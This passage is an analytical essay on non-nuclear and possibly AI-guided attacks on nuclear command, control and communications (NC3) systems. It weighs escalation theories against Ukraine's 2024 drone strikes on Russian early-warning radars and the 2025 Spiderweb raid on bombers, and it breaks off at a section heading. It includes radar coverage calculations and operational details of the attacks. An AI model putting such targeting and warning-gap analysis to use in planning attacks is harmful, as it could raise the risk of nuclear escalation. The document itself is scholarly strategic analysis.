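# AI-Enabled Non-Nuclear Attacks on Nuclear Command Systems and Their Effect on Nuclear Stability

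## Nuclear command systems and the dispute over non-nuclear attacks on them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, communication links, headquarters and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. Deterrence depends on it as much as on the warheads, since a threat to retaliate carries little weight if the order might never arrive. Non-nuclear attacks can also damage NC3. Missiles and drones with conventional explosives can destroy a radar, a cyber operation can corrupt a network, and an anti-satellite weapon can disable a satellite that watches for launches. Since at least 1991, when the political scientist Barry Posen published *Inadvertent Escalation*, specialists have argued over whether such damage during a conventional war could lead to a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

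Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the dispute. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (October 2025), Su, Wan and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argued that AI gives technologically limited states, including those without nuclear weapons, new means of attacking a stronger adversary's nuclear command system. They added that nuclear-armed states have begun to write non-nuclear threats into their nuclear doctrines. Both claims build on the older dispute, and understanding them requires some knowledge of which parts of a command system can be attacked.

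### From a launch to an order

Public documents describe the American nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) system more fully than the others, so it serves best as the example, though not as a template. Su and colleagues note that NC3 structures vary widely and remain opaque, and that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an American system of over 250 components, many of them decades old.

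If a country launches a ballistic missile at North America, the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect the heat from its engines within minutes of liftoff. The satellites send their data through relay stations on the ground to a control station at Buckley in Colorado. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear deterrence, sets out what the operators do next. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained the text under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute's director, Hayes (2026), explains the instruction in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, and cautions that newer procedures may have replaced some of it but thinks the basic design still holds.

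The instruction divides warning into three stages. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or sun glare. Discrimination means using the missile's location and direction to determine whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means sending the result to command centres. Operators can adjust the rate of false reports but cannot reduce it to zero.

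Radar stations in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain provide a check by tracking missiles in the middle of their flight. American practice, called "dual phenomenology", is to look for both heat detected from space and a radar echo before an alarm reaches the people who might order a nuclear reply. This guards against false alarms like the one in 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system malfunctioned and reported an American missile attack that did not exist.

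NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace command, then validates the evidence and warns both governments, and the President is brought into a conference. Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists four functions that the system must perform in order. It must detect and characterise the attack, connect the President with senior advisers, carry the decision to the forces as an authenticated "emergency action message", and keep control of the surviving forces. If the President wants to act before the missile lands, the first three must be completed during its flight, which takes less than thirty minutes for an intercontinental missile fired from Russia.

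Strategic Command's operations centre in Omaha sends the message to missile silos, bombers and submarines over secure telephone lines, undersea cables, radio and the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellite constellation. Two types of aircraft, the E-4B and the E-6B, serve as flying command posts if the fixed ones are lost, and the E-6B carries equipment for launching land-based missiles from the air. Cortino and Murphy summarise the requirement for the whole system as "always/never", which means that an order from the President must always get through and no weapon may ever detonate without one.

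Much of the equipment also serves conventional war and is therefore called "dual-use". The SBIRS satellites report short-range missiles as well as intercontinental ones, and the same station in Colorado feeds both a regional warning network and the strategic one. Regional commanders accept more false alarms in return for speed because their troops have little time to react, while strategic warning has to be unambiguous. In 2011 ground units in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan took data straight from warning satellites for the regional network. The radars in California, Greenland and Britain have two missions of equal priority, warning of an attack on North America and supplying tracks to missile defences. The AEHF satellites carry both nuclear and conventional traffic. Anyone who attacks one of these systems to win a regional war also attacks part of the nuclear system. Specialists call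 this mixing of nuclear and conventional functions "entanglement".

### Who needs the warning

How much the damage matters depends on how the owner planned to use the warning. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, usually with missile submarines hidden at sea. A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities, and if it succeeds, it removes the enemy's second-strike capability. A state that doubts its missiles would survive such an attack may plan to launch on warning, firing them after its sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. American officials tend to prefer the term "launch under attack", meaning a launch after several independent sensors have confirmed the attack. Su and colleagues find that term misleading because the American missiles would still leave before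 anything had detonated.

The effect of losing a radar therefore depends on a state's forces and launch plans. A state with submarines at sea and no plan to fire early can still retaliate if its communications hold, but a state that counts on launching its silo missiles before they are hit has lost something its plan depends on.

Su and colleagues define strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability). A state that comes to distrust its warning system can respond by launching weapons within ten minutes, but it can also respond by building more silos and mobile missiles over ten years.

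Nuclear escalation does not always come from a decision to escalate. In a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer distinguish deliberate escalation, which a state intends, from accidental escalation, which follows from a mistaken or unauthorised act. Inadvertent escalation falls between the two and occurs when a state acts on purpose but does not foresee that its rival will treat the act as crossing a line. Concerns about entanglement are mostly about inadvertent escalation.

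### Acton: a conventional attack with nuclear effects

The argument took its current form in the work of James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) gives the example of a conventional war in which China fires non-nuclear ballistic missiles at American bases. American warning satellites detect the launches and alert the missile defences. Disabling the satellites would let more missiles through, so China would have a reason to attack them that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Acton concludes that China or Russia would have strong incentives to strike American warning assets in such a war, and that even limited strikes could undermine the American ability to watch for a nuclear attack. The same holds for American strikes on Chinese or Russian systems.

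Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, a shorter restatement, calls such strikes "incidental attacks" and gives four reasons why he expects more of them. Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons and precision-guided munitions now threaten more of the command system. The American system relies increasingly on dual-use equipment, as the Russian and Chinese systems probably do. Cost-cutting after the Cold War reduced the American system's spare capacity, though he found too little public information to judge whether the Russian and Chinese systems have also lost capacity. Finally, all three militaries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on the enemy's command and communications.

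Acton traces three routes from an incidental attack to nuclear use. One is "misinterpreted warning". The attacker wants to get conventional missiles past the defences, but the victim sees only that someone is blinding its warning systems, and knows that a nuclear first strike might well begin that way. It may think the attacker is preparing such a strike and respond with nuclear threats, alerts or worse. In cyber operations, an intruder who has entered a warning network only to read it can also look to the owner like one about to shut it down.

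Another route, the "damage-limitation window", concerns the United States in particular. American war plans openly include damage limitation, which means trying to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them, and this requires a working command system. If Washington expected an attack on its own system, it could worry that it would lose the chance to limit damage before the war turned nuclear, and it might act sooner. Readers took this to mean that the United States could disarm China or Russia, and Acton added a preface to say that it could not, now or in the foreseeable future. He argues that leaders in a large war might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they may not understand how badly it would work.

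Crisis instability is the oldest of the three ideas. A state may use its nuclear forces because it fears losing them otherwise. In a hypothetical example Acton gave in 2019, China adopts a policy of launch under attack and then loses dual-use warning radars to American conventional strikes. He adds that incidental attacks on the United States or Russia would be less dangerous if those countries relied less on launching early.

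Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) argue in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* that war between nuclear-armed great powers is unlikely, but that technology is raising the nuclear risk if one breaks out. Technology can also change which equipment counts as dual-use. Acton judged that, as of 2019, only one of the big American warning radars, at Fylingdales in Britain, was likely to play a significant part in defending against non-nuclear ballistic missiles. If Russia or China acquired longer-range non-nuclear missiles, other radars would take on a conventional role too, which would give an opponent a reason to attack them. Russian warning satellites would also gain a conventional role if the United States deployed non-nuclear gliding missiles, because they would probably be the best existing means of detecting the launch.

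Acton studied the American rivalries with Russia and China. He thought it highly likely that a war between any two nuclear-armed states would carry the same dangers, but said he had not done the research to judge their severity.

### Kroenig and Massa: why would anyone fire?

In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kroenig and Massa (2021) ask why a leader whose command system is under conventional attack would decide to launch a nuclear weapon. They find the usual answers in the literature vague, and they think most of them rest on a single idea, "use it or lose it".

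Kroenig and Massa call that a false dilemma because a frightened leader has other options. The leader can surrender, negotiate, retaliate with conventional weapons, or attack in space or cyberspace. The leader can also send submarines to sea, put bombers on alert, move mobile missiles to safer locations, or make nuclear threats in the hope that the other side backs down. Against an opponent who can retaliate, they argue, nearly all of these are better than a nuclear first strike, which would invite the attack the leader fears. They add that if second-strike forces deter nuclear attack, as almost all deterrence theorists hold, they should deter a frightened state as well as a calm one. They also argue that a limited strike with one or two weapons, meant to shock the enemy into stopping, coerces mainly through the threat of further strikes, which a state with a vulnerable arsenal cannot make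 convincingly.

There is also an operational objection. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour and first seen 100 kilometres away leaves about six minutes to identify it, tell the leadership, decide, transmit the order and fire. The objection seems right for a single aircraft that might carry a nuclear bomb. It is weaker against Acton's case, where the warning system goes down during a war that may last for weeks and the leadership has days to consider what the enemy intends.

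The reply is strong against crisis instability, and anyone who still believes in that route needs to explain the leader's reasoning. The reply is weaker against the other two routes. Kroenig and Massa list alerts and missile dispersal among the sensible alternatives, but an adversary can misread those moves too. Kroenig and Massa also concede that alerts or delegated launch authority could plausibly raise the risk of an accidental detonation. The damage-limitation window hardly depends on "use it or lose it", because it concerns the state with the strongest forces. Kroenig and Massa themselves allow that striking first might make sense to leaders who believed they could disarm the enemy completely, and Acton worries that some leaders might half-believe this.

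Kroenig and Massa also argue that entanglement can be good for stability. Dual-capable missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, increase the number of targets that a disarming strike would have to destroy. A state that is losing its command system may sue for peace. An attacker who fears a nuclear response may also leave dual-use systems alone, which they call deterrence through entanglement. They suggest that China may place nuclear and conventional missiles together on purpose. By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Entanglement* traces the Russian habit of housing nuclear and general-purpose forces together to economics and administration.

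The idea is also in tension with their paper's main argument, which is that a state would be foolish to respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons. Entanglement deters attackers only if they believe the state might do so. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that the deterrent effect holds only to the degree that leaders believe entanglement theory. They advise Washington not to rely on nuclear threats alone to protect its satellites and command system.

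Their last argument is historical. American bombers that could carry nuclear weapons flew conventional raids in the Korean War, and reconnaissance versions of such bombers flew over the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Indian Mirage 2000 jets, the mainstay of India's airborne nuclear force, bombed Pakistani positions in 1999 and flew strikes again in 2002 and 2019. None of these missions led to nuclear use. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition bombing destroyed Iraq's command system about as thoroughly as any in modern war, yet Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons.

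The historical record is of limited help. Korea, the Soviet overflights and the Indian raids all concern weapons that could have carried nuclear warheads, but none involved the loss of a nuclear-armed state's warning or command system. Iraq did lose its command system but had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that they had no comparable case of a blinding attack on a nuclear-armed state's command system. Strikes since then on warning radars in Russia and elsewhere come closer than any case available to them.

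### What would count as evidence

If the attacked state does not use nuclear weapons, that does not settle the dispute. Kroenig and Massa predict restraint every time, and Acton predicts it most of the time, since he claims only that the attacks raise the risk of nuclear use. Even if that risk were one in fifty, a short list of cases would probably include no nuclear use. Nuclear threats and alerts do not clearly distinguish the two views either, because both sides expect them. Acton sees them as steps towards war, while Kroenig and Massa see them as substitutes for it.

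Other evidence would better distinguish the two accounts. Acton's would be supported if the struck state's leaders mistook a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one, if they delegated launch authority or readied weapons for immediate use, or if the attacker did not consider its target's nuclear role. A longer-term move by the struck state towards launch on warning would also support it. Kroenig and Massa's account would be supported if the victim understood the attacker's purpose and responded in kind, or concentrated on protecting its forces. Their idea of deterrence through entanglement predicts that attackers will spare dual-use targets that they have the means and a military reason to hit. If attackers keep hitting such targets, that deterrence is weak, even if the attacks do not lead to disaster.

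Both sides of the dispute mostly had wars between two nuclear-armed states in mind, but in recent cases the attacker had no nuclear weapons. Such an attacker cannot be preparing a nuclear first strike, so "misinterpreted warning" is much less of a concern, unless the victim suspects that a nuclear-armed ally is helping or waiting to strike.

### Where AI comes in

Su and colleagues argue that AI-enabled weapons may appeal especially to states short of money or technology, because such weapons could shift the nuclear balance without a full-scale nuclear arsenal. By AI-enabled they mean that machine learning does part of the navigation, target recognition, planning or coordination. They also suggest that American allies such as Japan might look for ways to disrupt an adversary's radars and communications if they came to doubt Washington's protection. Their argument is mostly about what could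 happen, but they also cite Ukraine, whose AI-guided drones, they write, damaged Russian early-warning radars, warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Their footnote cites a single news report about how Ukraine trained the AI for one raid on airfields, which is thin support for the claim about radars.

Their claim about doctrine needs the same care. They cite French, American, North Korean and Russian texts from 2017 to 2024, which they describe, without mentioning AI, as responses to advanced conventional capabilities and to non-nuclear-armed states. Nuclear-armed states could be rewriting their doctrines because of non-nuclear weapons in general, with AI playing little or no part.

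AI can do four jobs in an attack. It can find targets by sifting satellite images and other data for things that are hard to spot. This matters most for objects that move, such as mobile missile launchers, and hardly at all for a large warning radar that stays in the same place for decades. AI can also navigate when the enemy jams satellite signals, for instance by comparing the view from a drone's camera with stored pictures of the ground. It can recognise the target in the last stretch of flight, so the weapon no longer needs a human operator and a radio link that the enemy might cut. Finally, it can coordinate many weapons, dividing up targets and timing arrivals to overwhelm the defences. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that the technology is brittle and that an adversary can deceive it, which matters more when the target belongs to a nuclear force.

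A drone needs none of the four if it flies to preset coordinates by satellite navigation or if a pilot steers it by video all the way to impact. But the wreckage of a radar looks much the same however the weapon was guided. Testing these claims against a real strike therefore requires knowing what the weapons hit and whether nuclear forces depended on it, what AI did in the attack that a pilot or a preset route did not, and how the nuclear-armed state responded in its retaliation, alerts and doctrine.

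## Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian early-warning radars, 2024

In April and May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked three large radars deep inside Russia. Two belong to the network that would warn Moscow of an American nuclear attack, and The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024) described the first strike on that network as apparently unprecedented. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the attacker and the targets fit the situation that SIPRI described in 2025, but AI's role in the attacks is much less clear.

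### What the drones hit

Ukraine's first target was the Container radar at Kovylkino, which it attacked on 11 and 17 April. Kovylkino is in Mordovia, southeast of Moscow and roughly 600 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. The Container is an over-the-horizon radar. It bounces its signal off the ionosphere, a charged layer of the upper atmosphere, so it can detect aircraft up to 3,000 kilometres away that the curve of the Earth hides from an ordinary radar. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian drones strike Russian radar in Mordovia again* (2024) attributes the second attack to Ukrainian military intelligence.

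The damage at Kovylkino is unconfirmed. Residents filmed a column of smoke, but the regional governor said air defences had shot the drone down, Newsweek reported. The claim that the radar stopped working comes from one anonymous Telegram channel, whose report the news site ostro.info repeated. According to Militarnyi's *Drones hit a Russian military facility in Mordovia*, the receiving antenna alone has 144 masts, each 34 metres high, in a field 1,300 metres long. A small drone could not have destroyed much of the antenna, though a hit on a control building or the power supply might have shut the station down temporarily.

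The strike at Armavir, in the Krasnodar region east of Crimea, caused far more alarm. The station has two Voronezh-DM radars, one facing southwest and one southeast, which can detect ballistic missiles up to 6,000 kilometres away. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) dates the attack to 22 May, but *Drones Target Russian Voronezh-DM Radar in Krasnodar Krai* (Militarnyi, 2024) dates it to the morning of 23 May. The station opened in 2009 to replace Soviet-built radars in Ukraine. Russia had ended its agreement to receive data from those radars a year earlier, calling them unreliable.

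A satellite image from 23 May shows debris around the southwest-facing radar. According to The War Zone, photographs taken from the ground seem to show severe damage to both radar buildings and more than one hit, but Liang counts only "at least one" damaged radar as confirmed. Stephen Bryen, a former American defence official, writes in Asia Times that a drone also hit a neighbouring building that probably housed the station's staff and communications. Radar antennas are delicate, and The War Zone noted that even limited damage can disable one for a long time. The images show only the outside of the buildings, so they cannot establish how long Armavir was out of service.

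On 26 May a drone reached the Voronezh-M radar near Orsk, close to the Kazakh border and about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. An anonymous Ukrainian intelligence source claimed that the drone flew more than 1,800 kilometres, a new range record for attack drones, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning System in Orenburg* (2024). Any damage was slight. Satellite pictures showed dark patches on the site that looked like traces of fire, but Liang found no visible damage to the radar. The resolution was too low to judge the damage, according to Charter 97's *Drone Strike*.

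### Could the radars detect Ukrainian missiles?

A Ukrainian official confirmed that the military intelligence directorate carried out the May strikes and said Russia used the radars to track Ukrainian drones and missiles. An American official said the sites had played no part in the war. Both spoke anonymously to the Washington Post, whose story the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024). The geometry of the radars' coverage can settle part of this disagreement.

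Unlike the Container's signal, a Voronezh beam travels in a nearly straight line while the ground curves away beneath it. The further away a target is, the higher it must fly for the beam to reach it. The lowest detectable height is roughly

h ≈ d·tan(e) + d²/(2R)

where d is the distance from the radar and e is the angle between the horizon and the bottom edge of the beam. R is the effective radius of the Earth, about 8,500 kilometres. The true radius is about 6,370 kilometres, but the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, and the larger figure allows for that.

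If a radar's beam starts 2° above the horizon, the radar can't detect a target 600 kilometres away that is flying below about 42 kilometres. The tilt of the beam accounts for 21 kilometres of that height and the curve of the Earth for the other 21. Ukraine's American-supplied ATACMS (Army Tactical Missile System), a ballistic missile with a range of 300 kilometres, climbs no higher than 40 kilometres, according to the physicist Theodore Postol in Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia's nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do*. On those assumptions, the beam would pass just over the missile.

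The real beam probably starts well below 2°, judging by a rough figure from Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces. In a post that appears in Charter 97's *Ukraine Breaks Through Russia's Nuclear ‘Shield’* (2024), he calculated that the western radar cannot detect anything below "20+ km" over Crimea, about 500 kilometres away. Allowing for the bending of radio waves, the curve of the Earth accounts for about 15 kilometres of that height. The remaining 5 kilometres or a little more would come from the beam's tilt, which implies an angle of about 0.6°. If Podvig made no allowance for the bending, the curve accounts for nearly 20 kilometres and the beam is almost level.

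| Distance from the radar | Lowest detectable height, level beam | Beam at 0.6° | Beam at 2° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 15 km | 20 km | 32 km |
| 600 km | 21 km | 27 km | 42 km |
| 700 km | 29 km | 36 km | 53 km |

With the lower angles, an ATACMS near the top of its flight over Crimea would be inside the beam. If it followed a simple ballistic arc with a 40-kilometre peak, it would spend about two minutes above 20 kilometres. This figure is rough because Postol says the missile starts to glide after its peak. The margin shrinks quickly further west.

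The missile must also be within the radar's horizontal field of view. Postol describes the western radar as pointing roughly southwest, so Crimea, almost due west of Armavir, is near the northern edge of its coverage, and most of Ukraine is outside it.

Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, concluded that Armavir could probably detect some ATACMS strikes. Postol concluded that it could not detect them "reliably". Both conclusions would fit a radar that catches the upper part of some flights at the edge of its coverage. The numbers favour Acton's views that detection was possible and that the gain to Ukraine was modest. He noted that ATACMS missiles had little trouble getting through Crimea's defences while Armavir was working.

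The Armavir attack may still have had some military value. The United States had recently sent Ukraine longer-range ATACMS missiles, which Ukraine first fired on 17 April at an airfield in Crimea. Acton thought the attack might have been preparation for the missile strikes on Crimea that followed about a week later. Even brief early tracking of a missile could help air defence crews if the data reached them in time. Bryen wrote that the Voronezh radars are linked to Russian air defences, including the new S-500 system, but Podvig doubted that Armavir was connected to anything in the area. If Podvig is right, the radar could have detected a missile without helping air defences shoot it down.

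Bryen went further and suggested that the radars might one day track German Taurus missiles. The geometry of the radar beams rules that out, because the Taurus is a cruise missile that flies close to the ground. It also rules out most of what the Ukrainian official claimed about drones. Even a level beam passes 15 kilometres above the ground at 500 kilometres from the radar, far higher than any attack drone flies. Acton calculated that Armavir could detect drones and aircraft only in unlikely circumstances.

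There is no military case for the strike on Orsk. At 1,500 kilometres, the curve of the Earth alone puts the bottom of the radar's beam above 130 kilometres, and the radar faces south, away from Ukraine, towards the Middle East and western China. When asked why Ukraine would attack a site so far away, the official told the Washington Post that Russia had "switched all of its capabilities for war against Ukraine". Ukrainian intelligence may have misjudged what the radar could do. It may also have wanted to show how far its drones could fly, which would explain why its source boasted about the distance.

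### What losing a sector does to Russian warning

Russia depends on ground radars more than the United States does because it has few warning satellites. Postol counted four working satellites in 2024 and said that watching the American missile fields around the clock would take nine. Even nine would cover only those fields. Russia therefore has to rely on radar alone to detect a missile fired by a submarine to the south, without the satellite confirmation that American operators look for.

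Postol illustrates the effect with a submarine in the Indian Ocean, at about the latitude of Mumbai, that fires a Trident missile at Moscow from about 4,500 kilometres away. On a slightly flattened path, the missile arrives in 18 to 19 minutes. With Armavir working, it enters a radar beam after about six minutes, but without Armavir, the radars near Moscow don't pick it up until eight or nine minutes after launch. Operators then need to track it for another minute or two before they can issue an alert, and Postol estimates that Russia's leaders would have at most six or seven minutes to decide.

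On these figures, losing Armavir shortens Russia's warning time by two or three minutes, while the lack of satellites over the oceans shortens it by about six, even with every radar working. Postol argues that the United States should have helped Russia build better warning satellites 30 years ago, since a Russia with more time would be less tempted to rely on an automated decision.

Postol's example of a missile launched from the Indian Ocean probably overstates what Ukraine's strikes did. The missile would approach from the southeast and cross the beam of Armavir's southeast-facing radar, but the clearest evidence of damage is for the one facing southwest. Postol writes that the attack shut down both radars but gives no evidence for it. His timeline also goes from Armavir to Moscow and omits the Orsk radar, which covers the Middle East, apparently survived, and might detect such a missile.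 Missiles from American silos would come over the Arctic, which Armavir does not watch.

Acton also thought that the system had enough overlap for its performance to suffer little. He worried more about what Russia would expect next. Ukraine had shown that it considered such radars fair targets, and Moscow had no reason to assume that the attacks were over. Ukraine's attacks on two south-facing stations within four or five days could only have added to that worry, since losing both would leave a real gap in Russia's southern coverage. Overlapping radars also help operators dismiss false alarms, as The War Zone pointed out, so a thinner network could give later warnings and more false ones.

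### Washington and Moscow

The United States told Kyiv that it was concerned about the strikes. An American official said in the Anchorage Daily News story that Russia might believe its nuclear deterrent was under attack, or that it had become less able to detect a nuclear launch. President Biden was deciding at the time whether to let Ukraine use American weapons against targets inside Russia, and soon afterwards he allowed Ukraine to use them against Russian units attacking from across the border. Acton argued against going further because, by striking the radars, Ukraine had shown that it would accept a higher risk of Russian nuclear use than was in America's interest.

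The Kremlin said nothing at first, which Acton attributed to embarrassment. Liang identifies Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, as the first official figure to acknowledge the attack. On 25 May Rogozin speculated that the United States had known about it or even directed it. On 3 June the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, threatened an "asymmetrical response" and accused Washington of irresponsibly failing to prevent the strikes.

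Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although the strikes arguably met a condition for nuclear use in its published 2020 doctrine, which covers attacks on sites whose loss would undermine a nuclear response. Neither Acton nor Liang reported a change in the alert level of Russian forces. Russia was holding exercises with tactical nuclear weapons near Ukraine at the time, but they had started on 21 May, before the attack on Armavir. The defence ministry had announced them earlier that month as a response to statements by Western officials.

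The outcome does not count against Acton's argument, because he called nuclear use a disproportionate and therefore unlikely response. He thought threats or a higher alert level were more plausible.

The Russian statements are more informative, because they give some idea of whom Moscow blamed. Rogozin blamed Washington directly, which is the misreading that Acton feared. Ryabkov complained that Washington had failed to stop Ukraine, which suggests that he saw the attack as Ukraine's own. Ryabkov's words are probably the better guide to official thinking, because he held a government post and Rogozin did not. But neither man's remarks show what Russia's military leaders believed in the first hours, when a misreading would have mattered most.

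The strikes also count against the idea that entanglement protects dual-use equipment. Ukraine attacked two of the most sensitive radars in Russia for a small military gain at best. Russia's nuclear arsenal did not deter the attacks, though American pressure may have had some effect afterwards.

Later operations against comparable sites have targeted systems with a more obvious role in the war. Ukrinform's *Partisans conduct reconnaissance of Russian radar station in Mordovia* reports that the resistance group ATESH sent an agent to record the Container radar's antennas, guards and power supply for the Ukrainian military. Well over a year after Armavir, Ukrainian military intelligence claimed to have destroyed a surveillance complex in the Smolensk region, west of Moscow. UA.News' *Ukrainian intelligence destroyed an air defense system* says the complex had a range of 2,500 kilometres against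 cruise missiles and supported air and missile defence units. It also cites open-source reports that the site belonged to Russia's space surveillance centre and that more than 30 jet-powered drones took part in the attack.

The Smolensk complex could help Russia defend against both Ukrainian missiles and air attack more broadly. In that respect it resembles the Container radar more than the Voronezh radars. Ukraine has also hit Nebo-U radars, which are ordinary long-range air defence radars, in the Krasnodar region. Such a strike has little bearing on Russia's nuclear forces, even if news reports describe the target as an expensive long-range radar in the same region as Armavir.

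### Did AI guide the drones?

SIPRI's claim that AI guided the drones is based on a report about a later raid. Acton, Liang, Postol and the Washington Post's reporters all discuss the 2024 radar strikes in some detail, but none of them mentions AI.

Bryen, who gives the most detail about the aircraft, claims that the Russians recovered Portuguese-made Tekever AR3 drones at Armavir. He says that Britain had paid for these reconnaissance drones and that someone had fitted them with four kilograms of explosives. But Acton wrote that Ukraine used indigenous capabilities. Bryen is a weak source on this point because he writes that the drones that hit Armavir flew 1,800 kilometres, the distance claimed for Orsk. Even if he is right about the type, he does not describe how the drones navigated.

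Hitting these radars did not require sophisticated guidance. Voronezh radars are typically 30 to 35 metres high and do not move, and their locations are public, as Bryen himself noted. A drone given the coordinates could hit one if its navigation kept working.

AI could have helped the drones navigate. Russian jamming had by then made some American guided missiles and shells almost useless, and a drone had to fly more than 1,500 kilometres over hostile territory to reach Orsk, so navigation by camera would have been valuable. Ukraine may have used it, but a drone could also have come close to a target as large as the radar by combining inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own motion, with satellite signals wherever they were available.

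The strikes therefore support only part of SIPRI's argument. Ukraine, a state without nuclear weapons, damaged a nuclear power's warning system at a site that Russia would have had strong reason to defend. The available evidence suggests that Ukraine used long-range drones and public coordinates, and no documented evidence supports the claim that AI made the attack possible.

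## Operation Spiderweb and AI-guided drones, 2025

On 1 June 2025, in an operation it named Spiderweb, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) flew small quadcopters into Russian long-range bombers parked at airfields, in one case 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine. Some of the bombers could deliver nuclear weapons. SIPRI's researchers cited the raid in support of their claim about AI, and this time the attackers themselves said AI had played a part.

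### From Chelyabinsk to the airfields

The SBU used first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. These drones fly little more than ten kilometres, according to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, so Ukraine had to bring them within five to ten kilometres of each base.

Preparation took 18 months. SBU agents set up a logistics company in Chelyabinsk, a city in the Urals, and rented offices and warehouses near the local branch of the FSB, Russia's own security service. They bought five trucks and hired drivers, who carried ordinary freight until the company looked genuine. Vasyl Maliuk, the head of the SBU, gave these details in an interview summarised in the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*. The agents smuggled the drones into Russia in parts, assembled them and hid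 them under the roofs of small wooden cabins. Each cabin had batteries and solar panels to keep the drones charged in case the attack had to take place at minus 40 degrees. Some of this equipment was under sanctions, and the SBU bribed Russian customs officials to get it through, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SBU unveils new details of strike* (2025).

On the day of the attack, the drivers set out for the airfields without knowing what they were carrying, and the Ukrainian agents had already left Russia. Four loads reached their destinations: Belaya in eastern Siberia, Olenya in the Arctic, and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo nearer Moscow. A fifth, bound for Ukrainka in the Far East, exploded on the way, according to *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) by the defence intelligence company Janes. The SBU's account lists only the other four bases.

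The roofs opened by remote command and the drones took off. Screen recordings released by the SBU show ArduPilot Mission Planner, free autopilot software popular with hobbyists, which can connect a drone to a distant pilot over a mobile network. In *We have the technology!*, an article in the journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, Winberg describes videos from Russian Telegram channels that show a cabinet inside one of the cabins containing communication modules with two SIM cards each. The pilots therefore probably sat in Ukraine and flew the drones over Russia's own mobile network.

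Winberg reconstructs a typical flight. The drone followed a preset route by satellite navigation, in some cases for more than six kilometres, and hovered at the last waypoint until a pilot took over. The pilot chose an aircraft, landed the drone on a weak spot, such as the wing of a Tu-95 or the top of a Tu-22M3, and set off the warhead. Each drone carried two 800-gram charges, which the SBU had designed to burn through the skin of an aircraft and explode inside. If a drone could not get a satellite position, a pilot probably flew it by hand from the start.

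### Counting the losses

Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. The Security Service of Ukraine's *2024* (2025), an annual report that also covers the first half of 2025, values them at over $7 billion. President Zelenskyy claimed that half were beyond repair, according to Air Data News' *Ukrainian drone attack on Russia reportedly destroyed a dozen planes, US says*. American officials gave much lower figures in Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). A senior NATO official in Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft* (2025) supported Ukraine's total but not its claim about how many were destroyed. Analysts at Janes and at OSW, a Polish state research institute, worked from footage and satellite images.

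| Count | Aircraft hit | Of which destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 41 | about half |
| Senior NATO official | 40 | at least 10 to 13 |
| American officials | up to 20 | about 10 |
| Janes | 14, and possibly 8 more | 12 |
| OSW | 13 | no separate figure |

Estimates from outside Ukraine agree fairly well on how many aircraft were destroyed. The dispute is mostly about damage, which is harder to see. A small charge can ground a bomber without leaving a hole visible in satellite images, so counts from imagery are best read as minimums. The NATO official's list is also incomplete, naming only 28 of 40 aircraft (15 Tu-95s, 12 Tu-22M3s and one A-50).

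Maliuk's claim that the raid destroyed 34 per cent of Russia's "strategic cruise missile carriers" appears to use the widest possible count. Russia had an estimated 110 to 123 bombers of the three types, based on the range for two of them in Starchak (2025), *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, and an estimate of 50 for the third. Forty-one aircraft is about a third of that, so the claim holds only if every aircraft that a drone hit counts as destroyed, including the A-50s, which carry no missiles. The 11 bombers that Janes counted as destroyed are about 10 per cent of the total, which matches OSW's estimate and the one German general Christian Freuding gave in StratNews Global's *Germany Says Ukrainian Strike Damaged 10% of Russia’s Strategic Bombers*. Starchak also cites a Financial Times figure of 20 per cent, but this refers to aircraft that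 were ready to fly, and many Russian bombers were not.

### Which aircraft had a nuclear role

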